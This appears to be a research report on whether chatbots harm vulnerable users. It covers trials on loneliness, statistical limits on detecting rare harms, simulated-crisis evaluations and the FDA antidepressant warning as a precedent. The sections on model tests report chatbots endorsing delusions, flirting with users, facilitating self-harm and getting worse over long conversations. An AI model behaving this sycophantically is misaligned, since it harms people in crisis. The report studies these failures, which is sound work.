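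In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with the companion chatbot Replika or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises what appears to be the same trial, 183 people took part for 21 days and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

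### Assigning the amount of use

Testing the dose explanation properly requires randomly assigning how much people use a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes such an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid them to give up AI, some for one day and the rest for two weeks. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more of other people. Most participants had used AI for practical purposes, so the effect does not seem to depend on treating it as a friend.

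This is better evidence for a dose effect than the OpenAI and MIT trial's comparison of participants by tenths of usage, because people did not choose their group. But they knew they were giving something up, and people who expect a break from AI to help them may report that it did. The sample also leaves out people who would refuse to stop for 40 dollars a week, presumably including the most dependent. The experiment understates the harm if heavy use hurts those people most, but two weeks without a chatbot might have made them worse if they rely on it because they have nobody else.

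### How an average can hide opposite effects

An average effect near zero can occur when a chatbot affects no one, or when it helps most people and harms a few. For example, if a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.1 points for nine users in ten and raises it by 0.9 points for the tenth, the average change is zero. If a trial reported only the average, the chatbot would appear harmless, even though one user in ten had become lonelier.

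Kirk and colleagues' results are compatible with large declines among a small share of users. They estimated the effect of the relationship-seeking versions on emotional health at 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. If one participant in a hundred had got worse by two standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average person to the bottom few percent, this would have lowered the average by only 0.02, which is well inside the interval.

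Researchers look for such differences with what statisticians call an interaction test. Suppose that the suspect group is people who were lonely before the trial. The usual model is:

outcome = a + b × chatbot + c × lonely + d × chatbot × lonely

Here "chatbot" is 1 for people who received the chatbot and 0 for the rest, and "lonely" is 1 for people who were lonely at the start. The effect is b on people who were not lonely and b + d on lonely people, so evidence that the effects differ is evidence that d is not zero. In the example above, b is −0.1 and d is +1.0 if the lonely tenth are the ones harmed.

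A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the chatbot harms lonely people more than others because only their result is significant. If the effect is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.14 among lonely people and 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10 among others, only the first is significant at the usual threshold. But the difference between them is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.17, which is little evidence that the effects differ.

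Testing whether chatbots affect vulnerable users differently takes far more people than testing their average effect. If vulnerable users make up a tenth of the sample, detecting a difference in effect takes about 11 times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and if they make up a hundredth, about 100 times as many. Most chatbot trials are barely large enough to answer their main question. The Replika researchers set out to test whether lonely people and people with mental health struggles are more susceptible, but with 183 participants they were likely to detect only a very large difference.

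Testing many traits creates the opposite risk, since one will eventually look important by chance. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to relieve distress and found that neither the six traits chosen in advance nor the initial severity of distress changed the effect. In later models, men (p = 0.003) and younger people (p = 0.044) appeared to benefit more. With nine tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is about 37%, so the finding on age could easily be due to chance. The finding on men is stronger, but it needs to be tested in a new trial that specifies it in advance.

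In the OpenAI and MIT trial, personal conversations seemed to reduce socialising further among people who already socialised little, by 0.04 points, and people who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent. Fang and colleagues present most such results as exploratory. They also measured initial dependence after a week with the chatbot, so that score may already include some of the chatbot's effect.

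Loneliness could make the effect of chatbot use on well-being better or worse. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was most positive among the loneliest people, but it also cites studies that point the other way. These are correlations, but if both patterns reflect real effects, a trial that recruited only lonely people could still find an average effect of zero. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, accepts that some subgroups show harms such as displacement of human contact and dependency-like use, but finds no causal estimate for the population as a whole.

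### Why trials miss rare, severe harm

Severe events may still occur at a low rate even if a trial finds none. If each person's risk of an event is p, the chance that none of n people has it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after no events among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Psychotic episodes and suicide attempts were not among the main outcomes of the OpenAI and MIT trial. Even if the researchers had looked for them and found none among the 981 people, the rate could have been as high as 3 ÷ 981, or about 0.3% in four weeks. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be about 3.7 million people.

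Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a button for reporting harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. By the rule of three, no reports of harm among 1,996 participants is still consistent with a reporting rate of up to 0.15%. The button would also have missed anyone who did not recognise the harm, as people with delusions often don't.

Comparing two groups is harder still. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then about:

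n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the risk without the chatbot, and p₂ is the risk with it. The table applies the formula to a chatbot that doubles the risk of some event.

| Risk during the trial without the chatbot | Risk with it | People needed in each group | Expected events in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
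| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |

Studying an event that affects one person in 10,000 thus requires about 470,000 people who stay to the end. At the OpenAI and MIT trial's completion rate, researchers would have to enrol 1.2 million, and paying that trial's fee of 100 dollars to each person who finished would cost 47 million dollars. Even among the more than 12,000 adults in the French experiment, researchers would expect roughly one such event. If one in 10,000 is the yearly risk and the trial lasts four weeks, each group needs about three million people.

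If severe harm falls mostly on a small high-risk group, a trial within that group needs only about 4,600 people, as the last row shows. But exposing those people to a chatbot that might make them worse is the hardest to justify ethically, and ethics committees usually expect safeguards that keep people in crisis out. The OpenAI and MIT trial's stated criteria required only that participants be over 18 and fluent in English, so it did not formally bar people in crisis, but a month of daily tasks and surveys would still have screened most of them out. That trial and Kirk and colleagues' recruited only adults, so neither provides evidence on minors.

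Questionnaires measure milder problems than job loss or hospital visits. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average score for problematic use was 1.20 near the start, on a scale whose lowest value is 1. A shift of 0.04 in that average doesn't show how many people lose a job or stop sleeping. Trials could also count hospital visits, but with a thousand participants there would be too few to compare. Pooling many trials helps with rare events, as it did for antidepressants, if the trials record those events in the same way.

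Researchers could also give half of a high-risk group a less sycophantic chatbot or a limit on overnight use. This raises fewer ethical objections than giving them a worse chatbot, and the numbers in the table apply equally to a safeguard that halves the risk. A company with a billion users could find enough participants for any row of the table. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them. This is reasonable, but people in a spiral may see nothing wrong with their chatbot and would be among the least likely to agree.

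## Model tests with simulated users in crisis

When a trial on people in crisis would be unethical, researchers can simulate the users instead. A script, a second chatbot or a real transcript supplies the messages, the model under test replies, and clinicians or another model grade the replies. This gives a failure rate for users in crisis, which an average over ordinary traffic would hide. Published tests suggest that chatbots respond worse to users who seem ill than to other users and that newer models often do better than older ones, but the tests don't measure how many people are harmed.

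### Scripts and simulated users

The simplest tests send every model the same messages. An early example, *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), ran 16 scripts on eight models. In each script, a user sends 12 messages, moving from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a plan to act on it. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded each reply 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for neither confirming nor denying it, and 2 for agreeing with it or adding to it.

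The average grade was 0.91, which the paper describes as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. The published standard deviation of 0.88 implies that the replies were a mixture of good and bad rather than mostly neutral, with about 44% challenging the delusion and about 35% endorsing it. Model averages ranged from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models did significantly worse on the half of the scripts in which the user hid the delusion and the harmful plan behind plausible requests. A safeguard that reacts only to openly alarming words would miss such users.

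In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the user. Each message responded to the chatbot's last reply, which is more realistic than a fixed script. They gave the simulated user one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, with at most ten exchanges per conversation. A model then graded how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

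Scores were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. As a control, the researchers simulated a healthy adult with the same six aims, and the chatbots' behaviour towards this user was significantly less concerning. Part of that gap comes from the grading, because a reply that encourages a bold business plan is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone in a manic episode. However, amplification would also depend on the user's condition, so the gap is not just a product of the grading.

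Elaine Shen and colleagues found a similar gap in replies to single messages in a 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They tested three versions of ChatGPT on 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 control statements, according to The Washington Times (2026). NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports that all three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic statements, while replies to the control statements mostly earned the best rating.

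The figure of 26 in the title of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, apparently compares replies to psychotic statements with replies to control statements. Such a ratio becomes very large when almost no control statement gets a bad reply, so it is a poor guide to how often the psychotic statements got one.

JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that the free version did worse than GPT-5, and noted that people at risk of psychosis may be over-represented among the poor. If they are, and if poorer people mostly use the free version, the people at highest risk would be getting the least safe product. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

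### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from real users instead of invented ones. The logs come from 18 of the 19 people whose donated chats the same group had already studied. Software and then eight researchers picked 677 excerpts of up to 20 messages, looking for clear examples of 16 behaviours. Twelve of these behaviours are sycophantic, delusional or relationship-building, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. Of the other four, two facilitate self-harm or violence and two discourage them.

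For each user message in an excerpt, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. This reply is not added to the conversation, so at the next message the model sees the original chatbot's reply instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grades every reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a reply counts as showing the behaviour if it scores at least 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour.

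The researchers tested 16 models. The table shows the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour for six of them and for the original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Facilitates self-harm | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 7.0 | 28.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
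| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.4 did best on most measures, but newer models were not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed them more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (61.9% against 47.7%). Larger models were not reliably safer either. One measure is not enough to judge a model's safety. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rarely endorsed a delusion or flirted, but it almost never discouraged self-harm.

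GPT-5.4's score of 70% covers every reply in the excerpts chosen for this behaviour, which can include replies to messages that don't mention suicide, so it does not mean that the model failed 30% of suicidal users. A chatbot that had just recommended a crisis line might also reasonably spend its next reply listening. The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them fails.

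The excerpts on facilitating self-harm come from only five people, so the small differences in that column mean little. Moore and colleagues repeated the main comparisons between models 18 times, leaving out one person each time, and the direction of the differences never changed.

### Failure in long conversations

DelusionEval's excerpts are short because longer ones are hard to anonymise and expensive to test. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building behaviour by about 6, after adjusting for how often the original chatbot had behaved that way. The researchers had to leave excerpts from near the start of a conversation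 out of the longer tests, so the 30.0% and 41.1% figures may come from slightly different sets of users.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that a long conversation history can also make a model safer. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe, over a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. Trained human coders scored the replies for risk and for safety, each from 0 to 3.

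GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro also got worse. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave stronger safety responses the more of Lee's conversation they had, sometimes admitting that earlier replies had been mistakes. A test of single messages would therefore have understated both the danger of GPT-4o and the safety of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant.

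Differences in the test conversations may explain why GPT-5.4 got worse in one study while GPT-5.2 Instant got better in the other. Lee deteriorates steadily throughout his conversation, and by the end it contains overwhelming evidence that he is ill. Real logs from people in a spiral also contain work, jokes and family news, which could make the warning signs harder to notice while the chatbot's familiar tone builds up. The studies also measured different behaviours, and Nicholls and colleagues based their comparison on 12 test messages with one reply each. Given this evidence, a developer can't assume that a chatbot that is safe in a simulated crisis will stay safe over months of real conversation.

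Some of the deterioration seems to come from the chatbot's own earlier replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a simulated conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were on average 0.41 points lower on the ten-point scale than without the replacement, a small improvement from changing a single message. This fits the analysis of the donated logs, in which chatbots that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it.

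### OpenAI's tests on hard cases

OpenAI tests new models on conversations that its earlier models handled badly. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to nearly 93% for the October version (OpenAI's announcement gives 92%). According to the addendum, these tests were deliberately difficult and their error rates are not representative of average traffic.

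The company also estimated the improvement in live traffic and asked clinicians to compare replies. The three methods give quite different results.

| Area | Undesired replies in the automated test | Fall in that test | Estimated fall in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
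| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians' comparison used a different older model, which may explain some of the gap, but OpenAI's choice of test cases probably explains some of it too. Almost any other model will look better than the original on a test built from the original's failures. The largest falls are in the two areas where OpenAI had just created the tests. The live-traffic figures are the better guide to what users experienced, even without the starting rates.

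In May 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT responded more safely after being trained to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation and given short safety notes on previous conversations. In long conversations, its "safe-response performance" improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

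OpenAI gave no starting rates, but a score that rose by half can't have started above 67%, because it would have ended above 100%. So before the update, ChatGPT probably gave an unsafe reply in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests. The tests used hard cases, so the rate for users was presumably lower. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail them. The 2026 tests were probably harder or graded differently, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

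### From a failure rate to an overall rate

Suppose that a chatbot replies badly to 5% of messages from people with signs of psychosis or mania. By OpenAI's estimate of October 2025, such messages are 0.01% of the total. The overall rate of these bad replies is then:

0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005

That is five per million messages, which would barely affect an average over all traffic. If the chatbot also made some ordinary mistake in 1% of its other replies, its overall error rate would be 1.0004%. If its failure rate with people in crisis rose tenfold to 50%, the overall rate would be 1.0049%.

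A random sample would need about ten million messages to include 50 of the bad replies, while a test would need only 1,000 crisis messages. This is the main reason to run such tests.

At 18 billion messages a week, five bad replies per million messages is 90,000 a week. This is not a reliable count of people harmed, because the 5% may be wrong for real users. Testing on deliberately difficult cases probably makes the rate too high, while testing on short scripts may make it too low. The 0.01% is also uncertain because it comes from an automated system with false alarms.

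A failure rate per reply also doesn't show how many people receive the bad replies. If the failures were spread at random across the 560,000 weekly users with these signs, at about three messages each, they would reach roughly 85,000 people. If they clustered in long conversations where the safeguards had worn down, with 30 bad replies per person, they would reach only 3,000, and the harm would be far more concentrated.

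The largest unknown is how often a bad reply causes an injury that would not otherwise have happened. If one in 1,000 did, 90,000 bad replies would cause 90 injuries a week. If one in 100,000 did, they would cause about one. No published study measures this probability, and it surely differs between a clumsy answer and active encouragement. The calculation also leaves out injuries that begin with messages nobody would flag, such as those in the early, harmless-looking stage of a delusional spiral, and injuries that good replies prevent.

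### Simulated and real users

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate excerpts from conversations with simulated users, and the clinicians called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. But this doesn't show that the conversations are typical. The researchers instructed the simulated users to draw out failures, and they describe these users as approximations that they did not calibrate against real patients. The University of Oxford, where the senior author works, warns against treating the results as a measure of how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use.

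The test conversations also stopped after ten exchanges, whereas some users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, as one reviewer pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). They could end earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so some chatbots may have lost the chance to recover. The reviewer also noted that the tests accessed the models directly, as developers do, without the memory and personalisation of the consumer apps.

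### Agreement between graders

Clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is. In the Weilnhammer study, two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, while a clinician's ratings and the grading model's correlated at 0.49. The study concludes that the model was at least as reliable as another clinician. That is true but not very reassuring, because the clinicians' agreement with each other was low. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, a difference between 92% and 97% on a safety test may depend on whose judgement the grading model learned to copy.

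Better instructions may help graders agree. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, three coders practised on 32 replies and settled their differences before scoring 40 replies with a reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most tests need thousands of grades, though, so researchers usually use models as graders.

A model might grade replies from its own family too generously. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the Claude models that had played the user and graded the replies with GPT-5, the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.02 to 1.9. It was still the safest model, but its score was now good rather than nearly perfect. DelusionEval has the same weakness, because GPT-5.1 graded the replies and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, came out best. OpenAI also helped to fund the work. On the 16 behaviours, GPT-5.1's agreement with the human majority was moderate (a kappa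 of 0.51), slightly below that of a Gemini model (0.56). GPT-5.4's lead is probably too large to be due to the choice of grader, but running the test again with a Gemini grader would settle it.

### Old transcripts and new models

Tests built from old transcripts can overstate how much new models have improved. DelusionEval uses excerpts chosen because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so a new reply to the same message would probably be better whichever model wrote it. When GPT-4o was run again on these excerpts, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%. About half of the apparent improvement from the original chatbots to GPT-5.4 therefore appears without any new model. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

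The choice of excerpts may not explain the whole difference between the two GPT-4o results. The original users' chats involved ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, and perhaps a more sycophantic version of the model. The test could not reproduce any of these, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore understate how often such behaviour occurs in some real products.

Old transcripts can also be unfair to new models. GPT-5.4 has to continue conversations that GPT-4o had already steered in a harmful direction, and it might never have let them get that far. On the other hand, developers can train their models on published tests, deliberately or not. The users in the logs were also responding to the chatbots of 2025. People who talk to a more sceptical chatbot may have different problems, for example by rephrasing a belief until the chatbot agrees. To detect such problems,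 researchers would need transcripts from users of each new generation of models, which for now only the companies have in large numbers.

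## The 2004 antidepressant warning as a precedent

None of the chatbot evidence so far measures how much more dangerous chatbots are for vulnerable users than for everyone else. Drug regulators once faced a similar question about antidepressants. Doctors prescribe the drugs for depression, which leads to many suicides, but some patients' families blamed the drugs themselves for suicides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually found that antidepressants raised the risk of suicidal thoughts and behavior among children, teenagers and young adults. Among adults of all ages combined, the risk had looked slightly lower on the drugs.

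### How the FDA found the risk

In 1991 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, made patients suicidal. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, presented a pooled analysis of its trials that showed no increased risk. According to an FDA (2006) briefing paper, most of the committee saw no clear evidence of a risk in adults, and they recommended no change to the label.

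Concern returned in 2003, when an analysis of several trials in children suggested that another antidepressant, paroxetine, might have led to suicidal thoughts and attempts. The FDA asked every company that had tested antidepressants on children to search its records for similar events. *The Food and Drug Administration's Deliberations on Antidepressant Use in Pediatric Patients* (Leslie, Newman and colleagues, 2005) describes the joint meeting in February 2004 where psychiatric and paediatric advisers discussed the question.

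The companies' records were hard to compare because each company labelled events in its own way, sometimes filing suicidal behaviour under vague headings such as "emotional lability". The FDA therefore had outside experts, led by researchers at Columbia University, reclassify the events without knowing which patients had received the drug. Three FDA scientists, Tarek Hammad, Thomas Laughren and Judith Racoosin, then pooled 24 trials of nine drugs with more than 4,400 patients, and published the analysis in 2006. The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* (2004) reports that about 4% of the children on a drug showed suicidality, against 2% of those on a placebo. The risk was 1.95 times as high on the drug as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98.

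Pooling was essential because the trials averaged only about 180 people in total. By the sample-size formula given earlier for chatbot trials, researchers need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. The pooled data still could not show whether the drugs caused deaths. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but if about half of the children took a drug, the risk of suicide among those who did could have been as high as one in 700, by the rule of three.

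In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, the strongest kind it puts on a drug's label. In the warning, the FDA told doctors to weigh the risk of suicidality against a child's need for treatment and to watch closely for it in the first months. The order covered all 32 antidepressant products on the FDA's list, although the trials had included only nine drugs.

The final wording was more cautious than the draft. PsychiatryOnline reported that the draft said antidepressants "increase" the risk, while the final version said they "increased" it "in short-term studies". The FDA also deleted a sentence stating that a causal role had been established in children. The deletion seems overcautious, since random assignment provides the best available evidence of causation, but the new wording accurately described what the trials had measured.

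### Opposite effects in adults

The advisers had also asked the FDA to look for the same effect in adults. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) pooled 372 trials with 99,231 participants. The odds ratio for suicidality on a drug compared with placebo was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.02), which suggests a slight benefit or no effect. Suicidality was very rare among the 22,000 people in trials for non-psychiatric conditions, whether they took a drug or a placebo, so the analysis by age excluded those trials. Without them, the odds ratio was 0.83.

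| Age | People | Suicidality on drug | Suicidality on placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases per 1,000 people on drug (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 7,400 | 1.34% | 0.80% | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | +5.3 (0.6 to 10.1) |
| 25 to 64 | 63,500 | 0.58% | 0.69% | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | −1.5 (−2.8 to −0.1) |
| 65 and over | 6,300 | 0.31% | 1.00% | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | −6.3 (−10.8 to −1.9) |
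| All ages | 77,200 | 0.63% | 0.73% | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) | −1.3 (−2.6 to 0.0) |

The overall average does not show the harm or the largest benefit. Under-25s were about a tenth of the patients, so their 5.3 extra cases per 1,000 added only about 0.5 to the average. People aged 65 and over had a larger benefit but were a smaller share of the patients, so they lowered the average by about 0.5. These effects cancelled out, leaving the average close to the result for the middle group.

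A different mix of ages would have produced a different average from the same drugs. If slightly more than a quarter of the patients had been under 25, the overall difference would have been zero. If half had been, the drugs would have appeared to add 1.7 cases per 1,000 people. Stone and colleagues therefore warn that their overall estimates do not apply to other populations. A chatbot's average rate of harm likewise depends on how many teenagers and how many office workers use it.

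*Regulation* (2026), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the FDA's advisers extended the warning to young adults without statistically significant evidence. The confidence interval for suicidality among under-25s does include 1. But for suicidal behaviour alone, meaning suicides, attempts and preparations, the odds ratio was 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09). More importantly, the odds ratio for under-25s was 2.05 times that for older adults (1.26 to 3.34), a significant difference. Chatbot trials are usually too small to run this comparison between groups, known as an interaction test. Stone and colleagues had also chosen the under-25 group in advance, because it was closest in age to the children in the earlier trials, rather than searching many groups for a striking result.

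The benefit for ages 25 to 64 is less certain. The abstract gives an odds ratio of 0.87 for suicidal behaviour in this group, but in the paper's table that figure is for everyone aged 25 or over. The table's figure for ages 25 to 64 is 1.03 (0.68 to 1.58), so any protection at those ages seems to be against suicidal thoughts.

Another objection is that the drugs may have made patients more willing to talk. Someone too depressed to describe suicidal thoughts might report them once the drug began to work, and the trial would record a new case. Stone and colleagues reply that greater openness can't easily explain why the effect varied so much with age, or why it was stronger for behaviour than for thoughts. Chatbot studies that count what users disclose face the same problem, and this reply applies to them only if their results show a similar pattern.

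Age may itself be a proxy for another factor. Stone and colleagues suggest that antidepressants have two separate effects, making some patients suicidal while relieving the depression that makes others suicidal. The increase in suicidal behaviour was largest among under-25s with psychiatric disorders other than depression, who perhaps had less to gain from the drugs. Their odds ratio was 4.82, but the interval was wide, from 1.08 to 21.4. If this explanation is right, the average for under-25s also combines people the drugs helped with people they harmed.

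The adult trials had other limits. Most lasted eight to ten weeks, and doctors would rarely have enrolled patients at the highest risk of suicide. Companies supplied the data, and their contractors classified the events, though without knowing who had received the drug. John Geddes, an Oxford psychiatrist, criticised the reliance on company-sponsored trials, according to HealthDay. Only eight people died by suicide, so the interval around the odds ratio for suicide (2.13) ran from 0.41 to 10.99, which is compatible with a large benefit or a very large harm.

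Stone and colleagues presented these results to the FDA's advisers in December 2006. *New Warnings Proposed for Antidepressants* describes the changes the FDA proposed in May 2007. The warning would cover ages 18 to 24 and state that trials had not shown the increased risk in adults over 24, and that the risk was lower in those 65 and older. The FDA also added that depression itself is associated with suicide, which Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* called unusual.

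### The dispute over what followed

Antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell after the warnings. When adolescent suicides rose, the FDA said it would monitor whether the two trends were connected, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA May Revisit Antidepressant “Black Box” Suicidality Warning*.

In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Christine Lu and colleagues compared records from 11 American health plans with projections from earlier trends. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was about a third lower than projected among adolescents, a quarter lower among young adults, and a seventh lower among older adults, whom the warnings didn't cover. The researchers had no reliable record of suicide attempts, so they counted poisonings by psychiatric drugs as a proxy. These rose by about a fifth among adolescents and a third among young adults, but deaths by suicide did not measurably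 change. Critics objected that the proxy includes accidents and misses most attempts, and that more direct measures showed no such rise.

Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on the 2014 study, led a 2024 *Health Affairs* review of the evidence. In MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality*, Roger McIntyre, a Toronto psychiatrist who was not involved, said the data suggested that the warning had made people less likely to get adequate care, and that this had led to outcomes including suicidality. Researchers who share this view estimate from American death records that there were almost 6,000 additional suicides among the young between 2005 and 2010. Youth suicides had been falling for 13 years and began to rise soon after the first warnings.

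However, a change in a national trend is weak evidence about its cause. Earlier studies had found that suicide rates fell as prescriptions rose, and Stone and colleagues pointed out that prosperity or better mental health services could explain both. Other factors could likewise explain a fall in prescriptions and a rise in suicides, and a financial crisis began during those six years.

The estimate of 6,000 deaths also requires a large effect. If the warning led a million young Americans a year to go without a drug they would otherwise have taken, causing 1,000 extra deaths a year would require the drugs to prevent one suicide for every 1,000 people treated. Even if they prevented every suicide in the group, its untreated suicide rate would have to be about 11 times the world average. That is possible among severely depressed people but seems high for everyone who might have received a prescription.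 This calculation leaves out any deaths the warning may have caused by keeping people away from doctors altogether.

The other side of the dispute relies mainly on trials, and *Duty to Warn* argues that these justified the boxed warning. Later analyses of trials in young people disagree about the size of the risk. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* cites one analysis that found suicide-related outcomes 58% more common on the drugs (relative risk 1.58, interval 1.02 to 2.45) and others that found no significant increase except with venlafaxine. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase deaths by suicide among the young.

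Both sides could be right, because they partly address different questions. The trials measured a drug's effects on patients in the first weeks of treatment, while Lu's and Soumerai's studies tried to measure the warning's effects nationwide. Antidepressants might make a few teenagers suicidal in the first month, while the warning kept many more from treatment that would have helped them over several years.

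### The warning in 2026

The FDA does not appear to have changed the age limit or removed the warning in 2025 or 2026. Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants*, a patient guide current to July 2026, still describes a boxed warning for children and young adults. *Regulation* compares the 2006, 2013 and 2024 versions of bupropion's warning and explains that an FDA labeling rule had required shorter boxes.

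Britain went further in October 2026, when its medicines regulator announced that patient leaflets would carry a new boxed warning pointing to information on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and that it expected a warning card in or on each box of medicine (MHRA, 2026). It said the aim was "not to discourage use" and urged patients not to stop treatment without speaking to a professional. A former consumer representative on the FDA's advisory committee, whose husband died by suicide five weeks after starting an antidepressant, complains in Acceptable Collateral Damage's *Why I Launched an Antidepressant Injury Petition??* that the American warning still stops at age 24 while the British ones cover all ages. If the adult trial results are right, a warning for all ages would alert many people whose short-term risk is lower on the drugs.

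Pooled trials can also lead a regulator to withdraw a warning. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove warnings about suicidality from a group of weight-loss drugs after an analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 patients showed no increased risk. The original warnings were based partly on reports about older weight-loss medicines. New reports from patients prompted the review, but individual trials had too few cases to show whether the drugs raised the risk.

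### What chatbot researchers lack

The FDA's finding depended on several things that chatbot researchers have only in part.

| What the FDA had | What chatbot researchers have |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to a drug or placebo | A few trials, mostly of adults and lasting a month or less |
| A known dose | Hours that users choose for themselves |
| Each patient's age | Ages that are often unknown or unverified |
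| One definition of suicidality for all trials | Different categories in each study |
| Power to obtain unpublished data | Whatever companies publish or courts extract |

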